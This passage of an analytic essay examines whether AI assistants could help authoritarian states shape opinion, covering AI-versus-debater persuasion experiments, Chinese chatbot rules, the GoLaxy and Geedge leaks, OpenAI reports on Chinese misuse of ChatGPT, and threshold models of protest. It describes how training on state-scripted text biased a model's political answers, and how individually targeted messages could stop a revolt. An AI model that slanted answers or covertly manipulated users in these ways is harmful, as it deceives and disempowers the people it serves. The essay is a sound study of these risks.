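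### AI against debating champions

The best evidence on how long political persuasion lasts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed British policy by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary internet users to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best could win £1,000.

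| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not clearly improve their results. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

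The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount it could write. It sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers forced the AI to write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The researchers did not rely on profiles of the participants.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

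### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated their opinions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The people who had been asked to donate got another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time.

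About 14% of the AI's effect on opinions therefore survived, although the margin of error ranges from 3% to 26%. The researchers had not planned the follow-up, and people who agree to another survey may differ from those who don't. Still, a lasting effect of almost two points from one conversation with an unfamiliar AI is notable. A desire to please the researchers does not easily explain it, because they had been out of touch with participants for months.

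The remainder also suggests that persuasion does not fade at a steady rate. In the earlier British experiment, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. Perhaps most people soon return to their old opinion while a few keep the new one. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and issues.

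### Whether repetition adds up

An assistant would not have to rely on one conversation, because it could renew the effect every day. Suppose a daily remark moves the schoolteacher's opinion by *g* points, and a share *s* of the accumulated effect survives until the next day. If every remark works as well as the first, the total effect will approach

*g* / (1 − *s*).

If 97% of a persuasive effect survives each day, about 40% remains after a month, as in the British experiment. At that rate, daily remarks that each move a user by half a point would eventually add up to a shift of about 17 points, more than a single conversation with the best AI persuaders produces. The shift would last as long as the remarks continued.

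But she may get used to the remarks. If each is 5% less effective than the last, the total effect peaks at just under five points after 25 days and then fades to almost nothing within a year. Whether assistants could slowly remake people's opinions depends heavily on which of these patterns is closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

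*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, they reported how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they still held their original view.

This design can show how people's answers change from week to week, but not how much of the change the AI caused, because everyone in the study used it. People are also poor judges of how much they have changed. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked talking to the AI. A year-long study would probably lose even more people.

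### Who controls assistants in China

Whether an assistant slants its answers depends on who controls it, and the Chinese government has considerable power over the companies that run assistants in China. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), summarised in AGORA, a database of AI laws, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The official Chinese text lists the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, among the bodies that approved them.

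In April 2026, five agencies, again including the Ministry of Public Security, published newer rules for chatbots that imitate people, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules took effect on 15 July. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists protecting national security and citizens' rights among their official aims. A December 2025 draft had repeated the requirement about core socialist values, according to another law firm, Baker Botts.

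Much of the final version protects users. Companies have to remind people to take a break after two hours, step in when someone seems dependent or severely distressed, and give users control over their personal data. Companies may not aim to control users' psychology or replace their social lives, according to a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Shortly before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the companions that users had created on their chatbots Doubao and Qwen (Stanciuc, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, 2026).

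A government that planned to win people over through AI companions would have had a reason to keep these companions popular. The withdrawals are therefore modest evidence that China's government does not currently have such a plan, or at least that it worries more about dependence and about private companies having this influence. But the rules only ban companies from manipulating users, and the party could still order them to do so.

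The rules also leave out work assistants, educational tools and services that answer questions, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The schoolteacher's lesson planner would probably be exempt. Assistants that people consult for facts may also be more useful to a government than emotional companions, since facts were what persuaded people in the experiments.

### State media inside the models

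A government can influence an assistant without giving its maker any orders, because models learn from text that the government has shaped. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in China in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched a large public collection of training text for wording from about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents matched, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the copies.

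The researchers then trained Llama 2, a small open model, on additional text. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The original model had called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy. Training on other state-controlled news about the same events had a weaker effect, so the change did not come merely from training on Chinese text about China.

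Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data commercial models are trained on, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same influence in the models' answers. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both Chinese and English. People who did not know which answer came from which language judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. Across other countries whose languages few people speak elsewhere, the less free the press was, the more the models favoured the government when answering in its country's language.

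These were old models, but the pattern has persisted. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, reports the same pattern in GPT-5.5. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, compared nine recent models. He reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages, and that its English answers repeated official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". A bias that appears in both languages could come from deliberate training as well as from the available text.

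Someone in China who gets around the censors to use an American chatbot may therefore still receive a milder version of the official view. The researchers have no evidence that governments intended this, but they expect governments to try it. They did not measure whether the slanted answers changed readers' beliefs.

Everyone who asks the same question in Chinese gets much the same slant, so this state influence on models is not tailored to individuals. It is more like a national newspaper than a friend, although newspaper readers know who publishes what they read.

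### An experiment that would test the claim

To find out whether an assistant can gradually change its users' politics, researchers would need to give several thousand people one for at least a year and let them use it for ordinary tasks. They would randomly assign each person to one of three versions:

- one with no political slant;
- one that slants its answers but remembers nothing about the user;
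- one with the same slant that also remembers the user.

Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of long exposure, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of personalisation, which condition (b) for a new kind of control requires. A polling company with no apparent link to the assistant should ask participants about their opinions, so that they don't answer to please the assistant's makers, and should ask again six months after the assistant stops. The researchers should also record what participants do, such as whether they attend a meeting, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in their petition experiments that effects on opinions did not predict effects on actions.

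The experiment would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16*σ*²/*d*² people, where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *σ* is how much people's answers typically vary. If answers vary by 20 points after adjusting for people's original opinions, detecting a one-point gain from memory would require 6,400 people per group, or 19,200 in all, to still be taking part at the end of the year.

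Cost is only one reason nobody has done this. Researchers would have to push people's politics in one direction for a year without telling them, and could not be sure of undoing the effect afterwards. An ethics committee might allow it for a harmless subject, such as opinions about a foreign country's railways, but people may change such opinions more easily than their loyalties. Models also change quickly. Waight and colleagues' paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the companies had essentially retired the models it tested.

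Companies could learn something more cheaply by giving memory to randomly chosen users first and surveying everyone later. But a company's normal assistant may have no political aim. The comparison would then show how memory affects trust and use, but not how much a determined government could change people's views.

An authoritarian government could run the full experiment on its own citizens without ethics approval, but the results would be hard to trust because citizens may hide their real views (preference falsification).

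## GoLaxy: profiles and tailored propaganda for the Chinese state

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that sells software for tracking public opinion. In 2025, two researchers at Vanderbilt University in the United States published 399 pages of its internal documents in an online archive (Goldstein and Benson, *The GoLaxy Documents*). The documents describe a system for profiling social media users, choosing targets among them and sending them propaganda through fake accounts. These accounts had to win the attention and trust of strangers, often on foreign platforms that try to remove such accounts, whereas an AI assistant already has its user's attention and usually some trust.

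### The leak and the company

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, a link to the files, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein asked Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, to help work out what they were. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the leaker seems to have been an employee angry about pay and working conditions. Most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

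An institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and the institute's deputy director chairs the company. GoLaxy is a small business. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) gives the company's 2022 value as $44.2 million. For 2020, GoLaxy planned to sell 42 million yuan (about $6 million) of products to security customers through five salespeople, three of whom it had not yet hired.

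GoLaxy told The New York Times that it was independent of the government, had built no bot network or psychological profiling tool, and had done no work on Hong Kong or on elections. It also said it relied mainly on public data and did not specifically collect data on American officials. But after the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Former American officials said that US spy agencies had information confirming its work for Chinese intelligence. Its denial of any link to the state is also hard to reconcile with who founded it. The government may not direct its daily work, The New York Times reports, but current and former officials have little doubt that the Communist Party ultimately controls the company.

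### From collecting posts to measuring the response

The system is called GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System. GoLaxy's team described it in a pitch to leaders of the Academy. The pitch probably dates from 2020, because the team spoke of Hong Kong's national security law as recent, and China imposed that law in June 2020 to suppress dissent in the city.

The software first collected posts and articles from 8 million sources and grouped them by the day's main political events. A separate group built profiles of the people posting, aiming to cover 200,000 of Hong Kong's estimated 750,000 Twitter users. Each profile recorded the person's sex, age, job, location and education, as well as when they were active and which topics they discussed. Having similar demographic facts about its opponents did not clearly make GPT-4 more persuasive in Salvi and colleagues' debates.

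The team then chose its targets from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users, identifying about 3,000 as the main participants in the argument over the security law and more than 100 as opinion leaders. All of them had argued in public, and the system had no way to find people who hated the law but kept quiet. The 180,000 accounts were equivalent to only about 2% of the city's population.

Software then helped staff write. It could continue a text, suggest source material, or turn one draft into several versions with the same meaning. This was about two years before ChatGPT was released. GoLaxy has since added the Chinese model DeepSeek to its public platform.

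The team posted the results through several hundred fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. Each fake person could have a nationality, a language, a time zone, interests and political leanings. One planning note proposed replying to "anti-China" accounts with reasonable-sounding comments, written by people with the help of an algorithm, to divide their followers. The Stasi had sent students to argue with the peace circle in Pankow for a similar purpose.

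The last step was to evaluate the effect and adjust. In a research proposal, the team listed this as work still to be done, along with tasks such as finding targets' psychological weak points. Another proposal was to secretly manipulate social media platforms' recommendation software into showing chosen content to chosen users.

Much of the effort went into making the speaker believable rather than fitting the message to the reader. The scheduling rules from November 2020 even allowed many fake accounts to post the same message at once. Goldstein and Benson nevertheless argued in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025) that GoLaxy customises content to each person's values, emotions and vulnerabilities. They acknowledged that the documents contain no examples of these tailored conversations. Without examples, nobody can check how closely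 a message fitted its target, let alone whether the fit made it more persuasive.

### Whom the company profiled

Many of the figures on Taiwan come from Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, whose analysis appears in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

| Whom the data covered | Number | Who gives the figure |
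|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | 117 current and former members | The New York Times |
| Members of the US Congress | All members of the 117th Congress | The Online Citizen |
| Other American political and public figures | Over 2,000 | The New York Times |
| American political figures | Over 4,000 | The Online Citizen |
| Taiwanese politicians | 170 | The Online Citizen |
| Taiwanese household records | About 23 million | The Online Citizen |
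| Accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform | 45.3 million | GoLaxy |
| Twitter accounts | 32.1 million | GoLaxy |

News reports on the American files differ on whom the number 117 counts. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) describes at least 117 sitting lawmakers, and The Record describes at least 117 Republicans. Someone may have mistaken the number of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to January 2023 and had 535 voting seats, for a count of people. However, The New York Times reports that every representative listed in the documents was a Republican, which would not be true of a complete list of Congress.

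The contents of the files matter more than their number. The Taiwanese politicians' files listed their party, jobs, birthplace, education and religion, along with a short biography, most of which could be found in an encyclopedia. The household records are more worrying, because they came from closed databases and there were roughly as many records as people in Taiwan. A government could use them to connect an online account to a home and a family. But it could not predict from them what anyone believes or what would change their mind, so they are only a starting point for modeling each citizen.

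The Online Citizen also describes a plan to sort people named in 50,000 news articles into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 people in each group. That minimum would tempt staff to fill a group even if too few people belonged in it.

### What existed and what worked

GoLaxy's team wrote the pitch to ask for support, so it had reason both to exaggerate its achievements and to stress what it lacked. It claimed that the system had "already produced certain political effects", but it also described its progress as the first step of a Long March and said that no state project had yet paid for the work. Its plan for 2021 named a leader for the work of raising fake accounts but no other staff.

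The team also believed other companies' marketing. It credited Cambridge Analytica with an important part in Ukraine's Orange Revolution, which took place in 2004, about nine years before the company was founded.

GoLaxy's data collection is well documented. One finished report on Taiwan, for the week ending 1 December 2023, covered 634,448 posts and reactions ahead of the presidential election. GoLaxy's analysts judged that the third candidate, Ko Wen-je, would probably be sidelined, but he won about 26% of the vote. They recommended using an online army to rebut the ruling party's claim that its main rival was selling out Taiwan. This advice used the same argument for the whole island and didn't require profiles of individual voters.

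There is less evidence of the fake accounts. Doublethink Lab confidently attributed four to GoLaxy, partly because company engineers followed or had befriended two of them. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund think tank, notes that the accounts researchers found were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Because platforms detect coordinated accounts, GoLaxy had to give each fake person a stable device and internet address, which made it expensive to run many.

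No public evidence shows that any of GoLaxy's campaigns changed opinions. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told The New York Times that such operations "are harder than they sound". During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's Covid policies. The Chinese government later abandoned those policies under public pressure. In Taiwan, the party that GoLaxy wanted to weaken kept the presidency but lost its majority in parliament. The newspaper found that former officials and experts disagreed about whether the company had contributed.

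### The market for public opinion at home

GoLaxy's attempts to influence foreigners grew out of a business that mainly serves officials inside China. Ohlberg describes a large industry that sells "public sentiment" services to the state. The party treats an outburst of anger online, known as a public opinion incident, as a possible threat to its hold on power, and an official who fails to contain one can damage his career. In 2016 the central government made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to such incidents. The police and propaganda departments now routinely buy monitoring services, and so do courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices.

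By 2009, GoLaxy was selling software that alerted organisations when damaging stories about them began to spread online. Its advertising cited the previous year's Sanlu scandal, in which contaminated milk powder poisoned babies. If a patient posted a video about a hospital that turned her father away, such a system could alert the hospital's managers before the story spread across the country. They might then apologise, try to have the video removed, or arrange for commenters to fill the discussion with praise for the doctors.

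Many companies compete for this business, and a large share belong to or came out of state media such as People's Daily and Xinhua. They also sell software for managing commenters. The Communist Youth League alone has organised a network of 20 million part-time volunteers to post comments. One product, "Army Dog", lets a manager hand out tasks and talking points, decide when and where people comment, and check their work. Another company advertises that the main features of its commenting system are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

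Ohlberg concludes that most of these systems still depend on human operators, and that fully autonomous ones are largely still being tested. Current language models can easily write the comments, so this is likely to change quickly. Companies are already building models such as DeepSeek's R1 into their products. AI may help them most abroad, where they have been short of staff who write foreign languages well.

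Little of this domestic work is tailored to individuals. The hospital's managers need to know that people are angry about the hospital, but they don't need a prediction of what one nurse thinks of the party. The commenters don't have to persuade anyone either. If they bury the patient's video under hundreds of cheerful posts, fewer people will see how many others share her complaint.

This warning system may still do more for a regime than propaganda matched to each reader, because officials can deal with a grievance while it concerns only one hospital. But it could also leave the central government badly informed. The managers who buy the system are the people the patient is complaining about, and they may prefer hiding the complaint to fixing it, which would make the city look calmer to Beijing than it is.

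### A profile for each citizen

A second leak, in September 2025, came from Geedge Networks, a company that makes technology for censoring and monitoring the internet. In the leaked files, Benson and Goldstein (2026, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*) found plans for a system that would combine each citizen's internet traffic, location and social connections in a single profile, which is closer to a per-citizen model than GoLaxy's profiles are. Geedge's researchers were exploring whether language models could use such data to predict what people they considered "harmful" would do next, and with whom. Police in Xinjiang had tried to anticipate trouble using much simpler rules.

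By 2024 the researchers were complaining about a shortage of advanced AI chips. They turned to knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts and the links between them, and looked for ways to get more out of the chips they had. Benson and Goldstein take this as evidence that American limits on chip exports slowed the project, and they want stricter limits. The timing supports them, although the company may have blamed a lack of chips for problems that had other causes.

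They acknowledge that the system's abilities are unclear and that its predictions may be weaker than its designers hope. They also point out that even a poor system can increase repression, since the police may act on its mistakes and people may fear it anyway. Geedge has exported its technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, so governments with far fewer engineers than China's may not need to build such a system themselves.

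### What AI developers have seen

Companies that run chatbots can see some of this work in how people use their products. OpenAI bans accounts it catches in covert operations and publishes reports about them. In February 2025 it described users working on a tool that supposedly sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

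That October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described how accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies used ChatGPT to plan surveillance, profile individuals and research critics. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* reports that one user drafted a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs' travel, compare it with police records and issue warnings. This shows that someone wanted to watch named people rather than general opinion, though a proposal is far from a working system.

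OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the most detailed case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement regularly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to harass and silence China's critics at home and abroad. The user also tried to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The operations involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models used to write posts and to monitor and profile targets. One report mentioned 300 operators in a single province.

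If each of mainland China's 31 provinces and regions had a team that size, there would be about 9,300 operators. That is roughly a tenth of the Stasi's full-time staff, in a country with more than 80 times as many people as East Germany. The comparison is loose, because the Stasi did many other jobs and China has other police. The Chinese officers used AI to reach more people with the staff they had, but they still needed a great many staff. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

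These cases are good evidence that officials use AI to profile and harass individuals, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often this happens. OpenAI can see only what people type into its own products, so its reports will miss an officer who does all his work on a Chinese model running on a police computer. The user in the February case was also editing reports on his own side's work, which officers may have exaggerated to please their superiors.

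### Why the effects are hard to measure

In June 2026, OpenAI described two more groups of accounts, probably from China, that had posted about American tariffs and data centres. The accounts seem to have had little impact, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026). Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but she writes that whether they change public opinion remains an open question (DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*).

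Laboratory experiments have shown that AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it. An influence campaign is harder to study because the people who run it choose whom to target, and outsiders rarely know who saw which message. Likes and shares are weak evidence, since they may come from other fake accounts or from people who already agreed. Other events during a campaign can also change how people behave. If Hongkongers posted less criticism after GoLaxy targeted them in 2020, the reason could be the new law, which threatened critics with prison.

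GoLaxy could have tested its system by targeting a random half of the 3,000 people and leaving the rest alone. If about half of those left alone stopped criticising the law anyway, comparing the two groups could reliably have detected a difference of about five percentage points. The test would still have had flaws, because people left alone might have seen the fake accounts' replies to those targeted, and because it would have measured what people were willing to post, which fear had already distorted. To isolate the effect of the profiles, GoLaxy would have needed a third group that received untailored propaganda.

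Harassment is easier to evaluate than persuasion, because the officer running it only has to see whether a critic stops posting. OpenAI argues in its newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that judging China's operations by likes and retweets misses the point, because those operations combine online manipulation with offline coercion. A smear that no stranger shares can still succeed if its target reads it, fears for her relatives in China and closes her account, but a researcher who looked only at public opinion would record it as a failure.

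## What private messages could do to a revolt: the models

When an officer frightens one critic into closing her account, the effect on the regime depends on how many other people were waiting to see what she would do. Social scientists study this with simplified models of crowds, which suggest how much a ruler could gain from knowing what it would take to make each person protest, and when he would do better to tell different people different things.

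### One hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd in which each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. The threshold depends on what the person hopes to gain and fears losing, so a student may have a lower one than a civil servant with a pension. The same reasoning applies to peaceful protests, and Kuran's protest cascades work similarly.

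In Granovetter's example, 100 people are standing in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. That brings in the person with a threshold of 1, the two of them bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining, so no one joins. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 thresholds are the same.

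A ruler who knew every threshold could therefore stop this riot by making one person slightly more cautious. A text message to that person about their daughter's university application might be enough, and it would give nobody else a new grievance.

But he would have to choose the right person. If he made the person with a threshold of 60 more cautious instead, 60 people would riot. If he chose at random, the riot would stop at about 50 people on average.

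Knowing who a person's friends are could also help the government. Granovetter imagines a man in a crowd of 100 who will join once half the crowd has. So far, 48 people have joined. The man has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. By his count, 63 out of 120 have joined, or 52.5%, so he joins too. If the government could convince him that two of those 15 friends had gone home, he would count 59 out of 120, or about 49%, and stay out.

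### What upsets the calculation

Preference falsification hides people's thresholds from the ruler, and many people probably don't know their own until the day comes.

Even a ruler with perfect estimates could suddenly lose his advantage. Suppose he has raised the second person's threshold to 2, and then the price of bread jumps and everyone's threshold falls by one. The two people who needed to see two rioters now need to see only one. They follow the first person, and soon all 100 are rioting again. If the shock lowered every threshold by ten, he could hold the riot to one person only if he had raised the thresholds of 11 people in advance, some of them by a lot. The collapse of Iran's currency in December 2025 was a shock of this kind.

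People also act unpredictably, which tends to help the protesters. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated crowds of 100 whose thresholds clustered around 25, with just enough variation to put the crowds at a tipping point. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the riots spread to nearly the whole crowd and the rest failed. But when people joined too early or failed to join about 3% of the time, the riots spread to everyone within 25 rounds. In crowds of 1,000 this took only ten rounds, though crowds of ten remained hard to predict.

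These errors never stopped a riot that would otherwise have succeeded. A few people who joined too early could fill a gap in the chain, including one a ruler had created on purpose. But the simulated rioters could wait many rounds for this to happen, whereas police might clear a real square within the hour.

Conversation can also undo the ruler's work. The game theorist Michael Chwe showed that the outcome depends so heavily on the first few people largely because Granovetter's model leaves out two-way communication. In the altered crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. If they phone each other and agree to go together, each will see two others in the street, the first rioter and the friend. The riot will again spread to all 100, even though neither person's threshold has changed.

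In a whole city, the ruler would also have to influence far more than one person. Suppose a million people have thresholds that average 25% of the population, with a standard deviation of 13 points. By Granovetter's method, nearly all of them would end up rioting. The riot would stop at 5.5% of the population only if no more than 5.5% of people had thresholds at or below that level, and about 6.7% do. The ruler would have to make about 12,000 people more cautious, and up to 55,000 others would still riot. Those 12,000 are only about one citizen in 85, but they are far more than the Stasi could have handled individually.

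He would also find it hard to tell whether his messages were working. Granovetter considers a city in which 1% of people have a threshold of 0%, another 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on. If crowds of 100 form at random, 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% will stop at one rioter. Police who sent warnings before every gathering would see about half of the gatherings produce at most one rioter, even if the warnings had no effect.

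### Propaganda that does not persuade

A government can also discourage protest with messages that nobody believes. *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026), a review of recent research, describes four ways propaganda can work.

Propaganda can work by ordinary persuasion. For example, a new curriculum that Chinese high schools introduced between 2004 and 2010 gave students a more favourable view of how China is governed. Propaganda can also work by *signalling*, in which a government shows its strength by imposing its messages on everyone, however unconvincing they are.

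Propaganda can also have a *collective influence*, by changing what people think others believe or will do. A woman who finds a slogan ridiculous may still stay out of a revolt because she suspects her neighbours believe it. Finally, officials can use propaganda as *upward messaging*, to show their superiors that they are loyal and competent. A mayor who covers his city in slogans may therefore care little about their effect on residents.

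In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang tested signalling in an experiment with 598 Chinese internet users in April 2016, randomly divided into four groups. One group read an extravagant poem about Xi Jinping, illustrated with a photograph of a slogan promising the party absolute loyalty. Another read a vicious editorial about Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the party. A third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely mocked television gala. The control group read no propaganda.

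Huang then asked what they thought of the country and its government, and whether they would join a "collective walk", a well-known code word for a protest. The table shows the difference from the control group. Opinion is the sum of five answers, each scored from 0 to 1, and willingness to protest is a single answer on the same scale.

| What people read | Opinion of country and government | Willingness to protest |
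|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.313 | −0.067 |
| Editorial about Ren | −0.203 | −0.084 |
| Report on the gala | −0.053 | −0.059 |
| Any of the three | −0.188 | −0.069 |

On a 0-to-100 scale, the propaganda lowered people's opinions by about four points per question and their willingness to protest by about seven. The gala report's effect on opinion was too small to distinguish from chance.

The propaganda may have made people more careful about what they told a stranger, which could explain part of the protest result, since that question was the most dangerous to answer. But more careful people would also have praised the government more, and those who saw the propaganda praised it less. Huang warns that a government that relies on such propaganda may be in trouble if its power weakens, because people will like it less than before.

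In an earlier study of Chinese university students, Huang found that those with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but were more likely to think the regime strong and less willing to take part in dissent. He measured exposure by how much students remembered from their compulsory political courses, which only 8% said they studied even somewhat actively. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post about the study, suggests that students who remember more may simply be better at judging how strong the government is. A reply signed "HF" points out that the study adjusted for students' overall academic standing. The later experiment is better evidence because it randomly assigned who saw the propaganda.

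The blog post compares such propaganda to Trajan's Column in Rome, which is 30 metres tall and has 184 carved scenes. People on the ground can't make out most of the scenes, but anyone can see that the emperor could afford to have them carved. By this logic, tailoring could even weaken the signal, because a government shows more power by making a whole country sit through the same dull news programme than by sending each viewer something enjoyable.

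### What everyone knows that everyone knows

Something is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) connects this idea to public ceremonies. *From Weddings to Football the Value of Communal Activities* quotes his remark that a ritual is also about "letting audience members know what other audience members know".

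A military parade shows each spectator the tanks, and also that thousands of others have seen them. If she was hoping that her neighbours would join a protest, she now has to consider that the tanks may have frightened them too. If the government instead sends her a private video of the same tanks, she learns how strong the army is, but not whether anyone else received the video. The government could tell her that everyone did, but she would have to trust that claim.

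*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports experiments on this difference. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit, or try to work with a partner for a larger one that they got only if the partner made the same choice. More people took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told both of them or when each partner learned the payoffs privately. People deciding whether to protest face a similar problem, though they risk prison rather than money.

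Public displays are risky for a ruler because the crowd can protest. When people jeered at Ceaușescu's rally, everyone in the square could hear them. The Monday marches in Leipzig were public in the same way. A government that replaces its rallies with private messages loses a way to display its strength but avoids gathering its opponents in one place.

A regime could get some of the benefits of both public and private messages by making a threat publicly and carrying it out privately. If the police announced on television that they would text everyone they recognised at a march, the threat would be common knowledge even though each text was private.

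### When one message for everyone works as well

Economists often study propaganda using *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a ruler decides in advance how the media will slant the news, and citizens know about the slant and allow for it. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2023), a paper by Arda Gitmez and Konstantin Sonin with the same title as Wintrobe's chapter, uses this approach to study how propaganda and repression work together.

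In their model, the ruler is either good or bad for the citizens. The media always praise a good ruler, and they praise a bad one with probability *b*. After a favourable report, a citizen raises her estimate that the ruler is good, using the same formula as for the cheering crowd in Gehlbach and colleagues' model, with *b* in place of *q*. She learns less from praise when *b* is higher, because the media then praise bad rulers more often.

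Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that the ruler is good, and will support him only if her estimate reaches 60%. The media can then call a bad ruler good at most 29% of the time, because if they did so more often, a favourable report would not raise her estimate to 60%. If the ruler threatens to punish his opponents, and she becomes willing to support him at 40%, the media can call a bad ruler good up to 64% of the time. After a favourable report she will support him, even though she still thinks he is probably bad.

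Gitmez and Sonin conclude that repression and propaganda reinforce each other. When repression takes fewer resources, the ruler uses more of both. Removing the most sceptical citizens leads to more propaganda, because those who remain need less convincing. Other researchers have argued that modern dictators use sophisticated propaganda instead of terror. If Gitmez and Sonin are right, a government that used AI to reduce the resources repression takes would probably produce more propaganda.

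Gitmez and Sonin then ask whether the ruler could gain by tailoring the news. Suppose a man starts at 50% and also needs to reach 60%. A newspaper written for him could cover for a bad ruler 67% of the time, compared with 29% for the woman's. If the ruler could decide who reads what, he would give each reader a separate newspaper. But if readers could choose, the man would prefer the woman's newspaper, because it is more likely to reveal a bad ruler.

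They prove that when each citizen freely chooses one source, the ruler can do no better with many tailored sources than with a single public one. The same is true if people can follow all the sources. Their proof does not easily extend to citizens with more than two options, such as supporting the ruler, staying quiet or protesting. Citizens in the model do not care what other citizens do, so the model fits private attitudes better than a crowd deciding whether to march.

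The result reverses if the ruler knows what each citizen thinks and can keep citizens from learning what others hear. He can then persuade more people with individual messages. Gitmez and Sonin doubt that a real dictator could do this, because sceptics hide their opinions. Rulers have sometimes judged people by an outward sign of loyalty instead, such as party rank. When Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, local party secretaries received the speech in writing, ordinary party members heard it read aloud, and everyone else was supposed to know nothing about it.

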